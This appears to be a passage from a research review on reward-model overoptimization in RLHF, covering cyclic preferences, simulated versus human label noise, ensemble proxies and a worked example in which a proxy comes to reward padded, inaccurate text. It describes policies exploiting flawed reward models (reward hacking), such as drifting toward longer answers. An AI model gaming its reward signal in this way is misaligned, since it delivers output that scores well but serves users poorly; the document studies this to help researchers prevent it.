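Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also trained policies against both kinds of model, in three rounds, and had GPT-4-Turbo compare the policies' answers with its own. With the 2B models and the team's own training method, the general preference model led to a higher raw win rate after the third round (48.3% against 44.2%). But the model's ability to represent cycles did not stop its policy from drifting toward long answers. They were about 20% longer than the other policy's, and when the benchmark corrected for length, the win rate was lower (37.7% against 42.2%).

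### Do cycles make overoptimization worse?

Errors that no scalar proxy can remove do not always cause overoptimization. In the three-group example, the proxy has an extra loss of 0.057, but it gives all three responses the same score, so optimizing the proxy does not favor any of them.

We need a definition of overoptimization that works without a true score. Win rates are the natural replacement for the score, but they depend on the opponent. A policy that gives A wins 67% of the time against an opponent that always gives B, but only 33% of the time against one that always gives C. An experimenter would therefore report an improvement with B as the baseline and a decline with C.

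One solution is to define a response's gold score as its average win rate against responses from the initial policy. This gives every response a single number even where preferences are cyclic. With balanced comparisons, a Bradley–Terry proxy also ranks responses by average win rate, so cycles need not cause overoptimization by this measure. Huang and colleagues rely on a related theorem, under which any set of pairwise log-odds is the sum of a difference in scores and a cyclic remainder that averages to zero over the population of responses.

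Intransitive gold preferences can cause overoptimization when the comparisons are unbalanced. Optimizing against the proxy trained on comparisons of A with B and B with C, but never A with C, moves the policy from an even mixture of the three responses toward A. The average proxy score rises by 0.69, but the win rate against the initial mixture stays at 50% throughout. With unlimited data on these same pairs, transitive gold preferences could not have produced this overoptimization.

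Another solution is to judge a policy by its worst win rate against any opponent. The best policy in the three-group example is then the even mixture, which wins half the time against every opponent, while a policy that always gives A can lose 67% of the time. A scalar proxy with equal scores doesn't prevent a shift from the mixture to always giving A, because it scores both the same. By this measure, losing variety during optimization can itself be overoptimization, even if the average win rate against the initial policy hasn't changed.

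The harm from cycles also depends on which responses they involve. Liu, Long and colleagues give an example in which three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats all three. Always giving the fourth response is the best policy by the worst-case measure, and a Bradley–Terry model trained on balanced comparisons also ranks it first. Under strong optimization, cycles among mediocre responses would therefore do little harm, but cycles among the best responses would matter more. Such cycles are plausible, at least with LLM judges, because GPT-4-Turbo had a higher rate of cycles when comparing systems of similar quality.

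Transitive labels therefore imply less overoptimization only under particular definitions and patterns of comparison, and the experiments described here do not test this directly. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues trained models on deliberately cyclic labels, as did Huang and colleagues, but both groups measured how well the models predicted preferences, not what happened to a policy optimized against them. Gao and colleagues did measure overoptimization, but they used gold scores, which rule out cyclic preferences.

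An experimenter could combine the two by using the hybrid model as the gold model and increasing the cyclic term from zero while keeping the scores fixed. A larger cyclic term would also change how random the sampled labels are, so the experimenter would have to adjust the temperature to keep the average noise constant. The resulting policies would need to be compared with both the initial policy and each other, since a cycle could affect their win rates against each other without changing their win rates against the initial policy.

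## Does simulated noise resemble human disagreement, and does it change overoptimization?

Human annotators often disagree, and some experimenters imitate this by reversing a fixed share of their synthetic labels at random. This flip noise resembles careless mistakes, which are probably only a small part of human disagreement. Flip noise makes overoptimization easier to observe, but overoptimization also occurs without it. The experiments described here don't show whether adding noise has any effect that using fewer labels, all of them correct, would not.

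### How often people disagree

Coste and colleagues put the agreement rate between human annotators at 60% to 75%, and reversed 25% of their synthetic labels to imitate the disagreement. If two annotators make mistakes independently, they disagree more often than either one is wrong, just as two sampled labels do. An error rate of 25% then produces 62.5% agreement, near the bottom of the reported range. The full range corresponds to error rates of about 15% to 28%.

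Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, collected error rates from earlier papers. They call a preference noisy if it disagrees with a reference, such as a domain expert's choice. (Yang Gao is not Leo Gao, who led the overoptimization study.)

| Who gave the preferences | Data | Share that disagreed with the reference |
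|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | MT-Bench (questions to chatbots) | 19% to 37% |
| Language models acting as judges | MT-Bench | 15% to 34% |
| Language models acting as judges | Reddit summaries | 22% |
| Language models acting as judges | Meta's helpfulness and safety data | Over 41% |
| Reward models | Reddit summaries | 21% to 27% |
| Reward models | WebGPT (answers written with web search) | 35% |

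Gao, Alon and Metzler summarize these figures as 20% to 40% noise, but only the crowd workers' rate measures human error. The other rates also include mistakes by the judge or reward model, so they are weak evidence of how much noise simulated human labels should contain.

### Four sources of disagreement

Some disagreements are slips, in which an annotator misreads a response or clicks the wrong button and would usually choose differently on a second look. A slip can reverse the choice even when one response is far better. Flip noise and the Mistake teacher in B-Pref both imitate slips.

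Other disagreements arise because the responses are so similar in quality that small details or the annotator's mood can decide the choice. These disagreements become rarer as the score gap grows. Sampled labels follow the same pattern, and the temperature sets how quickly errors become rarer.

Disagreement can also come from lasting differences between people. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a detailed answer that one user prefers and another finds too verbose. Each user would probably make the same judgment if asked again, so neither is making a mistake.

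*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* shows that such differences can replace the logistic noise in sampled labels. Each annotator adds a personal bias to the true score of each response and always picks the higher total, so the labels look random even though no annotator chooses at random. The derivation assumes that the difference in bias is independent from one pair to the next. In reality, someone who dislikes long answers will dislike them on many prompts. If a few people label most of a dataset, a proxy can therefore learn their tastes.

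Finally, annotators can share a bias. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists two examples: finding longer answers more helpful and preferring fluent answers that are wrong. A shared bias doesn't show up as disagreement, because everyone makes the same error.

Suppose quality and length vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1, and every annotator judges a response by its quality plus half its length. The annotators would agree on every pair but pick the lower-quality response in 15% of them. An experimenter could reproduce that error rate by flipping 15% of correct labels at random, but with enough data a proxy would still learn the right order from the flipped labels. A proxy trained on the annotators' labels would learn to reward length, and more data would only reinforce this.

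### Annotators who contradict themselves

Asking the same person twice helps separate lasting differences in taste from mistakes and close calls. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for self-contradictions in two datasets with 100-point ratings, PRISM for chatbot responses and PluriHarms for the harmfulness of prompts. They paired similar items rated by the same annotator and counted ratings at least 15 points apart as inconsistent. By this measure, annotators were inconsistent on 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms.

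The PluriHarms figure overstates the problem. In 392 of the 673 pairs, one prompt was more harmful than the other, so a careful annotator should have rated them differently. In the other 281 pairs, the two prompts had the same meaning. Annotators' ratings of the two differed by more than 15 points in 29% of these pairs, and by more than 30 points in 17%. One annotator rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

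To find out why annotators contradict themselves, Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 inconsistencies in PRISM where the annotator had rated exactly the same response to the same prompt.

| Explanation | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The annotator had no real opinion | 25 | Ratings of 10, 50 and 100 for a routine reply to "Hello" |
| The annotator formed an opinion on the spot | 14 | Ratings of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model |
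| The rating process failed, for instance because the annotator misread the response | 4 | Ratings of 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the prompt |
| The annotator had a real but unsettled opinion | 1 | Ratings of 63 and 85 for agreement with a political statement |

Slips appear to explain only a minority of these contradictions, though the sample is small and the classification depends on the researchers' judgment. Most involved responses that gave the annotator little basis for an opinion or could reasonably be judged in several ways. This looks more like the randomness of a close call than like flip noise.

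Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that the ratings of less consistent annotators skew in one direction. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts. Flip noise doesn't reproduce this skew, because it flips all labels at the same rate.

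It is unclear how much of this bias would carry over to pairwise comparisons. An annotator who rates every prompt 13 points lower than a colleague still ranks the prompts in the same order, so the difference disappears when both choose the more harmful of two prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model.

### Noise that depends on the example

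Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, object to a fixed flip rate because an annotator's chance of making an error depends on what they are reading. In their model, the annotator first makes a choice with Bradley–Terry probabilities, and outside factors such as distraction then reverse it with a probability ε that differs from pair to pair. If p is the probability that response A wins before any reversal, the probability that the label favors A is

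(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

With p = 0.88 and ε = 0.25, this comes to 0.69. A logistic formula predicts ε from the length of the pair's responses, how improbable they are under the language model, and the difference between their estimated rewards. Training fits this formula together with the language model. When ε reaches 0.5, the label carries no information and the pair contributes nothing to the training loss.

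An experimenter could use the same formula to produce synthetic labels, for instance by flipping 10% of labels for short responses and 40% for long ones. This would be more realistic than a fixed rate and could represent confusion about long responses, but it would still leave out shared biases, such as a preference for long responses. Xu, Ye and colleagues chose properties that stay the same when the two responses swap places, so a label is equally likely to be flipped whether the longer response is better or worse.

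### What a proxy learns from flipped labels

If an experimenter flips 25% of deterministic labels at random, the better response has a 75% chance of winning in every pair, so the log-odds are log(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 whatever the gold gap. Sampling labels at a temperature of 0.85 also makes 25% of them wrong in the standard-normal example, but the errors are more likely in pairs with small gold gaps.

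| Gold gap | Errors with 25% flips | Errors with sampling at T = 0.85 | Log-odds with flips | Log-odds with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25% | 47% | 1.10 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 25% | 24% | 1.10 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 25% | 9% | 1.10 | 2.35 |
| 3 | 25% | 3% | 1.10 | 3.53 |

A scalar proxy can match the log-odds from sampling, but not those from flips once a prompt has three ranked responses. If 25% of labels are flipped, the better response wins 75% of the time in every pair, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.10. But if A scores 1.10 above B and B scores 1.10 above C, then A scores 2.20 above C, which is too large a gap for that pair. When all three pairs are equally common, the best fit puts neighboring responses 0.76 apart, so it predicts that the better response wins 68% of the time between neighbors and 82% between A and C.

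This mismatch adds only 0.013 to the loss, and the proxy still ranks the responses correctly, so it would not affect best-of-n sampling. But it does change the gaps between scores. For the four responses with gold scores of 0, 0.1, 2 and 2.1, the best fit to unlimited flipped labels is about 0, 0.59, 1.14 and 1.73. Flipped labels keep the proxy's scores finite, which deterministic labels don't, but the gaps between nearly tied responses are still about as wide as the gap between very different ones.

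### What flips cost in data

Flips mainly increase the number of comparisons a proxy needs to learn the same thing. If a label counts as +1 when it favors the better response and −1 when it favors the worse one, correct labels average +1. A flip rate of ε lowers that average to (1 − ε) − ε = 1 − 2ε.

At the start of training, flips therefore multiply the average push toward the gold ranking by 1 − 2ε, while the random variation stays about the same. As with sampled labels, the experimenter needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons to compensate.

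| Flip rate | Agreement between two annotators with this error rate | Flipped labels needed to replace one correct label | Correct labels equivalent to 46,000 flipped ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 1.6 | 29,000 |
| 25% | 62.5% | 4 | 11,500 |
| 35% | 54.5% | 11 | 4,100 |
| 45% | 50.5% | 100 | 460 |

Sampled labels lose less information than randomly flipped labels with the same number of errors. At T = 0.85, where 25% of labels are wrong, the equivalent calculation gives a factor of about 2 instead of 4. Most of the sampling errors fall on pairs with close gold scores, which carry little information about what makes a response good even when labeled correctly. An experimenter who matches the human error rate but uses random flips may therefore make the proxy harder to train than human labels would.

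These factors describe the start of training, and noise can do more harm later. When all labels are correct, a single label can rule out a possible ranking, but when some are flipped, it can only make that ranking less likely.

### The experiment of Coste and colleagues

Coste and colleagues compared overoptimization with and without flipped labels. Their gold model was a 7B reward model from AlpacaFarm, a simulator of human feedback. A 1.4B policy wrote two responses to each of 46,000 prompts, and they labeled the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained some proxy reward models on these labels and others on a copy with 25% of the labels flipped, and repeated part of the experiment with 35% flipped. The proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. They optimized against the proxies with best-of-n sampling (up to n = 12,500) and with PPO.

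The purpose of the study was to test whether an ensemble of proxies resists overoptimization better than a single one. Each ensemble had five proxies, trained on identical data but with different random seeds, and the team tried three ways of combining their scores:

- the average score
- the lowest score
- the average score minus a penalty for disagreement between the proxies

The last two methods are conservative, because a response scores well only if all or most of the proxies give it a high score. In best-of-n sampling with 44M proxies, neither conservative method showed any overoptimization, with or without flips. Taking the average score led to overoptimization only when the labels contained flips.

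This result may have occurred because all five proxies trained on the same flipped labels for five epochs, so they could have learned some of the same mistakes. Averaging can cancel errors that differ between the proxies but not errors they share. Drawing different flips for each proxy would test this explanation. If averaging then stopped the overoptimization, shared mistakes were probably the cause.

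Flips also made the five proxies disagree more. Without flips, the variance of their scores started low during PPO and nearly tripled when the policy optimized their average. With flips, it started much higher and grew about 2.5-fold. With the penalty for disagreement, it grew by only about 20%.

The benefit of an ensemble looked larger with flips, partly because the team measured it as a percentage. In best-of-n sampling, ensembles raised the final gold score over single proxies by about 30% without flips and about 75% with them. If single proxies score lower after training on flipped labels, the same absolute gain becomes a larger percentage. The ensemble with a disagreement penalty selected a response with a higher gold score than a single proxy's choice in 57.2% of cases without flips and 58.2% with them.

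In PPO with 25% of labels flipped, a single proxy needed a KL penalty weight of 0.2 to prevent overoptimization, which noticeably reduced the final gold score. For the conservative ensembles, a weight of 0.01 was enough and didn't notably reduce the score. The ensembles still helped at a 35% flip rate. These results support using ensembles with noisy labels, but they are less informative about how much of the overoptimization the noise caused.

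### Overoptimization without noise

Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels when they replicated the original overoptimization curves, because they found overoptimization hard to observe without this noise over their limited range of n. They note that this is consistent with an earlier noise experiment with AlpacaFarm. However, Gao and colleagues had already observed overoptimization with deterministic labels, which always match the gold model's ranking.

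Overoptimization therefore does not require noise, as Coste and colleagues' results confirm. Some of their single 44M proxies overoptimized in best-of-n sampling even though their labels were all correct. The proxy with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize, while others with lower losses did. An average over five such proxies can hide a decline in only some of them.

The two studies also searched through different numbers of responses, up to n = 60,000 for Gao and colleagues and 12,500 for Coste and colleagues. These limits are close in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence (3.16 and 2.90), but a small change in d near the peak corresponds to a large change in n. In the earlier example with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at an n of about 1,400. Lowering β to 0.16 moves the peak to about 47,000, which is within Gao and colleagues' range but beyond Coste and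 colleagues' range.

Even a peak inside the range can be hard to see. With β = 0.2, the gold score at n = 12,500 would be only 3% below its maximum. Flips could have made overoptimization visible simply by moving the peak to a smaller n. If so, the ensembles that showed no overoptimization may have peaks beyond 12,500.

Proxy size doesn't explain the difference well. Gao and colleagues used proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, a range that includes all three sizes in the later study. They also trained on 90,000 comparisons, about twice as many as the later study, which should have delayed overoptimization. The studies also differed in their prompts, pretrained models and number of training epochs. Any of these could have shifted the peak, so comparing the studies can't show how much of the difference is due to noise.

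### Changing the amount and type of noise

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) tested more noise levels in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, the conference version of *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models*. The paper reports over 12,000 runs, using six language models and two datasets. The researchers sampled labels at six temperatures between 0.1 and 2, which made 5% to 38% of the labels wrong. They trained each proxy on 40,000 comparisons and measured the gold score of the response it selected out of 500.

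One study compared the usual Bradley–Terry loss with a simpler method, which trains a classifier to predict whether a response won or lost without seeing its opponent. The Bradley–Terry proxies did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. As the error rate rose, the classifiers' gold scores fell less than those of the Bradley–Terry proxies. Testing only with deterministic labels could therefore lead researchers to choose a training method that does worse on human data.

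The choice of pairs also mattered. When Sun and colleagues paired responses of middling quality from the same prompt, the proxies often failed to improve the gold score. These pairs had small score gaps, and randomly chosen pairs had gaps almost as small. Comparing responses to different prompts widened the gaps and led to better proxies. With sampled labels, wider gaps also mean fewer errors, so part of this improvement may come from lower noise. The study doesn't establish how noise affects overoptimization, because it measured the gold score only at n = 500, and one measurement isn't enough to tell whether the score had already peaked.

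Gao, Alon and Metzler compared three types of noise at the same error rates, spaced five percentage points apart. They flipped labels at random, sampled them with probabilities based on the score gap, or added normally distributed errors to the gold scores before picking the winner. An 11B gold model provided the scores, and they trained a 770M policy directly on the labels with DPO. They then counted how often the trained policy's responses had higher gold scores than its responses before training.

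| Error rate in the labels | Effect on the policy's win rate |
|---|---|
| Below 30% | Each additional 10 percentage points of errors costs less than 10 points |
| Above 40% | Each additional 10 percentage points of errors costs 20 to 30 points |
| 45% | Still above 50% |
| 50% | Below 50% |

The formula for the number of comparisons needed for each correct label predicts the steep decline above 40% flips. Going from 10% to 20% flips raises that number from 1.6 to 2.8, but going from 40% to 45% raises it from 25 to 100. The often-repeated finding that adding 10 percentage points of noise can lower win rate by 30 points therefore applies only to labels that are already close to random.

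The type of noise made no significant difference to the win rate. This is surprising because flipped labels should require about twice as many comparisons as sampled labels when 25% of labels are wrong. The datasets may have been large enough that halving the useful data changed little. The calculation also covers only the start of training, and the advantage of sampled labels may shrink later.

A further experiment did find a difference between the types of noise. The team removed pairs for which the gold model's Bradley–Terry probability for the better response was below a threshold. A threshold of 0.8 removed over half of the data but improved the policy if the noise came from sampling or from errors in the scores. It didn't help against flips, because flips are as common among clear pairs as among close ones. Stronger KL regularization and higher dropout (randomly switching off parts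 of the network during training) generally didn't help against any type of noise.

These experiments can't show whether the types of noise differ in their effect on overoptimization. DPO has no separate proxy to optimize against, and the team compared finished policies without measuring how the gold score changed as optimization increased. Two types of noise could produce equally good policies after moderate training even if the gold score peaks at a different amount of optimization for each.

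### Does noise do more than reduce the amount of data?

Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer comparisons overoptimized more. If 46,000 labels with 25% flips are equivalent to 11,500 correct ones, flips should increase overoptimization just by reducing the effective number of labels. Experiments need to test whether flips increase it by more than that reduction would.

One theoretical argument suggests that they might not. Gao and colleagues consider a proxy whose score equals the gold score plus an independent, normally distributed error. Among responses with a given proxy score, the average gold score then rises in proportion to the proxy score, with a slope of

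Var(gold) / [Var(gold) + Var(error)]

If the error's variance is a third of the gold score's, each extra point of proxy score adds 0.75 points of gold score, however strong the optimization. Such errors lower the initial slope α but never make the gold score fall.

But random label errors don't have to produce this kind of error in the proxy, because the proxy generalizes from its training data. It can learn a wrong rule from a few wrong labels and apply it to many responses. Suppose a certain phrase makes any response worse but appears in only three training pairs. The response containing it loses all three if the labels are correct, but if each label has a 25% chance of being flipped, it has a 16% chance of winning at least two, and the proxy may learn to reward the phrase. If there are 1,000 such phrases, this could happen with about 160 of them, and best-of-n sampling would select responses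 that contain them.

A dataset with a quarter as many pairs and no flips would contain each phrase less than once on average. The proxy would learn nothing about many of the phrases, but no flipped labels would favor them. The proxy might still reward some by chance or because they resemble something good. The example shows how flips could cause extra overoptimization, but not whether they do in practice.

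An experimenter could test this by comparing a proxy trained on noisy labels with one trained on fewer, correct labels. For 46,000 comparisons with 25% of the labels flipped, 11,500 correctly labeled comparisons would be a reasonable starting point. The formula is only approximate, so the experimenter should adjust the size of the smaller dataset until both proxies predict correct, held-out labels equally well.

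The experimenter would then optimize against both proxies and compare the gold score curves. If the curves coincide, the noise has the same effect as losing data. If the gold score peaks earlier with the noisy proxy, the wrong labels do additional harm. Each condition needs several proxies, because Coste and colleagues found that validation loss did not predict which individual proxies would overoptimize.

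Training a third group of proxies on all 46,000 pairs, with a soft label of 0.75 for the better response, would help explain any difference. On average, these labels push the proxy toward the same scores as flipping 25% of the labels, but they contain no random errors. If the flipped labels led to more overoptimization than the soft ones, the cause would be the random errors rather than the lower confidence that flips teach the proxy.

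Two groups have already run parts of this experiment. Coste and colleagues trained 44M proxies on datasets of several sizes, with and without flips, but they used the results to show that ensembles help at every size. Sun and colleagues varied the noise level and the number of comparisons together, so their data could show whether a noisy dataset and a smaller, cleaner one lead to the same gold score at n = 500. But the proxies might differ only under stronger optimization, so a full test would have to continue optimizing until the gold score falls.

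## Does it matter whether the proxy can represent the gold reward?

A proxy that can reproduce the gold score exactly can still be overoptimized, because a limited number of labels is consistent with many other scoring functions. But labels are easier to learn when the proxy can represent the score that generated them, and easier still if the proxy and the gold model started from similar pretrained networks. Human labels probably lack both advantages, which is one reason to suspect that synthetic experiments understate overoptimization.

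### What an exact fit requires

Labels are realizable if some setting of the proxy's parameters reproduces the process that generated them. With the Bradley–Terry loss, this requires three things:

- The proxy network can compute the gold score, apart from its scale and a constant for each prompt.
- The randomness in the labels has the form that the loss assumes.
- The labels depend only on text that the proxy reads.

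| Labels | Can the proxy compute the score? | Does the noise fit the loss? | Does the proxy see everything that matters? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled from the score gap | Depends on the two models | Yes | Yes |
| Deterministic | Depends on the two models | Only as the scores grow toward infinity | Yes |
| Deterministic, then 25% flipped | Depends on the two models | No | Yes |
| Human | Perhaps no single score exists | Probably not exactly | No |

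The misfit from flipped labels is small and leaves the ranking intact, but other misfits can do more harm. When no setting of the parameters fits, training finds the setting with the lowest average loss, so the result depends on which pairs the experimenter labeled. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example with four responses in two groups. In comparisons between the groups, the average log-odds of the true preferences favor the first group, but the best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward gives that group the lower average score. More data would not correct this.

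A gold reward model takes only the prompt and the response as input, so its labels can't depend on anything else. Annotators also draw on outside knowledge, their own circumstances and their mood. Unlike a passing mood, outside knowledge doesn't act like random noise. If an annotator rejects a response after looking up a citation and finding that it is invented, a proxy that can't check the citation can learn only the surface features that tend to accompany invented ones.

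A judge that reads one pair at a time also can't notice when a policy repeats itself across many stories, though a person reading many of them would. In one of Raychev and colleagues' experiments, 94% of the policy's stories opened with the same line at the point where the gold model rated the policy highest.

Differences between annotators cause a similar problem if the proxy's input doesn't identify the annotator. Suppose 30% of annotators prefer response A by a score gap of 4, while the other 70% prefer B by a gap of 1. The average gap is 0.5 in favor of A. But if annotators choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, A wins only 48.3% of comparisons, so the proxy learns a gap of 0.07 in favor of B. A larger proxy would learn the same gap, because its input would still not identify the annotator. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes reward learning in such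 cases as a hidden social welfare function, meaning that it weighs one group's interests against another's using weights that nobody chose.

### Why gold labels may be too easy

Gao and colleagues built their gold model and all their proxies on the GPT-3 architecture. During pretraining, a language model develops features that represent properties of text, and preference training mostly teaches a reward model which of them to reward. If the gold score is a simple combination of features that the proxy also has, the proxy needs relatively few labels to learn it. Human judgments, however, may not be a simple combination of those features.

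Shared pretraining could also affect the measurement. Labels cover only a small part of what a policy can write, and outside that part a reward model's scores depend on its pretraining. If the gold model and the proxy have the same biases from pretraining, the gold score may stay high for responses that people would reject.

Reward models keep biases from pretraining. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models based on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They had the models score possible one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models ranked words about achievement relatively higher, and Gemma-based models did the same for words about relationships. Even when a developer had trained one model of each kind on the same preference data, the Gemma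 version scored variations of "Love" highest, while the Llama version preferred "Freedom".

Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the pretrained language models, before any preference training. They then trained their own reward models on identical data and report that the difference persisted. One-word answers are very unlike ordinary responses, so the study doesn't show how much these differences affect typical comparisons. But it does show how a reward model may score responses for which preference data offers little guidance, and strong optimization often produces such responses.

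Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, isolated the effect of pretraining more precisely. At each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, they pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, which determined the initial parameters and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, giving 25 reward models for every task and size.

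On held-out data from the training distribution, the 25 models had nearly the same accuracy, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. They differed more on responses selected by best-of-n sampling. Reward models from the same pretraining run as the model used for selection scored the selected responses higher than models from other runs did, and this difference persisted at larger sizes. For summaries and assistant responses, two reward models from different runs gave their highest scores to different responses out of 16 more than half the time.

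Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that an evaluation may understate reward hacking (their term for overoptimization) if the evaluating reward model was pretrained on the same data as the one being optimized. This concern applies only partly to Gao and colleagues' experiment. Their gold model and proxies differed in size, so they came from separate pretraining runs, like the pairs that disagreed more in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment. But Gao and colleagues' models still shared an architecture and presumably much of their pretraining text. Eisenstein and colleagues' models also shared both, so their experiment can't show how much more two reward models would disagree if they shared neither.

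In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, a small model predicted gold labels slightly better than a larger model predicted labels from people, though the comparison is rough. Their 32B Qwen3 gold model, trained on 21,000 pairs, matched the Reddit votes on 79% of held-out story pairs. A 4B Qwen3 proxy, trained on about as many gold-labeled pairs, agreed with the gold model on 83.2% of the same held-out pairs.

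This is consistent with gold labels being easier, but votes are also noisier, and the two models were trained with different methods. Before training, the 4B proxy agreed with the gold model on only 60.0% of pairs, so coming from the same model family did not give it the gold preferences in advance.

### Is a larger gold model enough?

Researchers can make the gold model much larger than the proxy, so that the proxy can't copy it exactly. A large model can detect factual or logical errors that a small one misses, much as an expert annotator notices errors that a reward model does not. If these errors affect the gold score, a small proxy has to predict the score from imperfect cues.

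A gold model's parameter count limits what it can compute, but its scores may be much simpler than that limit allows. If a 70B model scored responses purely by their length, a tiny proxy could reproduce its scores. A real gold model's scores are more complex, but no one can tell from its size how much they depend on the capacity it has beyond the proxy's.

Larger models also retain biases from pretraining. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities of "Freedom" and "Love" in 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, which ranged from 1B to 70B parameters. In every pairing, the Llama model gave "Freedom" a higher probability relative to "Love" than the Gemma model did, and the difference generally grew with model size. Choosing a larger gold model from the proxy's family would therefore probably not make their biases less similar.

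Gao and colleagues' proxies ranged from a two-thousandth to half the size of the gold model. Across these sizes, the coefficients followed smooth, approximately logarithmic trends. Gao and colleagues interpret the decline in β, the coefficient for the harm from further optimization, as a smooth improvement in robustness. If proxies became able to represent the gold score at some particular size, we might expect β to drop suddenly at that size, but it did not.

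These trends don't show how much of the improvement came from better representation. Every proxy in the comparison trained on the same 90,000 labels, and larger proxies generally learned faster from additional data. Larger proxies could have been more robust because they could represent the gold score more closely, because they learned more from the same labels, or both.

### Approximation error and estimation error

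Statisticians divide the proxy's error into approximation error and estimation error. Approximation error is the difference between the gold score and the best score the proxy could produce with any parameters. Even unlimited data would not remove it. Estimation error is the difference between that best score and the one the proxy actually learns from a limited dataset. If the gold score is realizable, only estimation error remains.

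Gao and colleagues hypothesized that two proxies with the same validation loss would be equally robust, whether they reached it through a larger network or more data. They found weak evidence for this in the gold scores after best-of-n sampling with n = 1,000. If the hypothesis is right, an unrealizable gold score would matter mainly because it limits how far the loss can fall. But validation loss is an average over ordinary responses, so two proxies with the same loss can make very different errors on unusual ones.

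### A realizable example that still overoptimizes

A proxy with two adjustable weights can show how estimation error alone causes overoptimization. Suppose each response has two features, accuracy (x₁) and length (x₂), and the gold score is simply x₁. The proxy's score is

r = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The proxy equals the gold score when its weights are 1 and 0. Labels sampled at T = 1 also have the noise that the loss assumes, and they depend only on x₁, which is an input to the proxy. The labels are therefore fully realizable.

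For ordinary responses, let accuracy be x₁ = u + v and length be x₂ = u − v, where u and v are independent and normally distributed with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. The correlation between accuracy and length is then 0.98.

Such data gives a precise estimate of the sum of the weights but a poor estimate of their difference. After 500 comparisons, the standard error is about 0.1 for the sum and about 0.74 for the difference. Gradient descent that starts with both weights at zero initially changes the sum 100 times as fast as the difference, so if training stops once the sum is about right, the weights will be close to 0.5 each.

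This proxy's score equals u, which has a correlation of 0.995 with the gold score, and the proxy orders 97% of ordinary pairs correctly.

Now suppose one response in 10,000 is padded with long, inaccurate text, so that x₁ = −2 and x₂ = 14. The 500 training comparisons contain 1,000 responses, so there is a 90% chance that none is padded. A padded response has a gold score of −2, but the proxy gives it a score of 6, which is higher than almost any ordinary response could get.

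| Number of responses (n) | Chance of selecting a padded response | Average proxy score | Average gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 2.54 | 2.46 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 3.50 | 2.74 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 5.21 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | Nearly 100% | 6.00 | −2.00 |

Best-of-n sampling improves the gold score up to n = 1,000, and the way the proxy divides the weights does little harm. With a larger n, it increasingly selects the rare responses in which greater length doesn't come with greater accuracy. Reinforcement learning could reach such responses sooner, since it can make padding more common once the proxy rewards it.

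Gao and colleagues use answer length to illustrate what they think causes β. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a proxy may learn to score longer answers higher even at lengths where they are no longer better. This explanation could apply even if the proxy can represent the gold score.

More data would eventually fix the linear proxy. A dataset of 50,000 comparisons would contain about ten padded responses, and most of them would lose to ordinary ones, which would sharply reduce the weight on length. But most of the improvement would come from those ten responses rather than the other 99,990. An experimenter could therefore correct the proxy with fewer comparisons by labeling pairs in which the more accurate response is the shorter one.

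### What theory guarantees when the model is correct

Theoretical results on Bradley–Terry estimation have the same gap between typical and selected responses. The bound in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, for instance, covers only the pairs in the dataset. Aouad and colleagues report that Zhu, Jordan and Jiao proved in 2023 that the best-fitting reward converges to the true one when the reward is linear and the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, but that a policy trained on this reward can fail.

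Zhu, Jordan and Jiao's remedy is pessimism, which scores each response at the low end of the range consistent with the data. It works if the data covers the relevant responses well enough. In the linear example, the proxy's score for a padded response has a standard error of about 6, because it depends heavily on how the weights divide. Subtracting two standard errors lowers the score from 6 to about −6. A good ordinary response loses much less, so best-of-n sampling would no longer select the padded one.

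Aouad and colleagues calculate how far preference data can improve a policy even if the policy uses the labels perfectly. In their idealized model, the gold scores of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s. No policy trained on M comparisons can raise the average gold score by more than

s √(2 log(1 + 2pM))

where p is the share of all responses that would be relevant to a given prompt. If p is 0.001, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises this limit from 2.0 to 3.6 standard deviations. The limit comes entirely from missing information, since the proof places no restriction on what the proxy can represent.

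However, a limit on improvement doesn't imply that the gold score will decline. The proof that policies can come close to the limit uses a proxy that scores each response by its expected gold score, given all the labels. Optimizing this proxy can't push the average gold score below the average proxy score, so the gold score levels off without declining. An ordinary reward model instead computes scores from a single best-fitting set of parameters, without accounting for uncertainty in those parameters. Overoptimization with realizable labels therefore comes from treating an uncertain estimate as exact.

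In their convergence theorem, Sun and colleagues assume that a known embedding, a list of numbers, describes each prompt and response, and that the true reward is a smooth function of those numbers. These strong assumptions about representation give the proxy the relevant features in advance.

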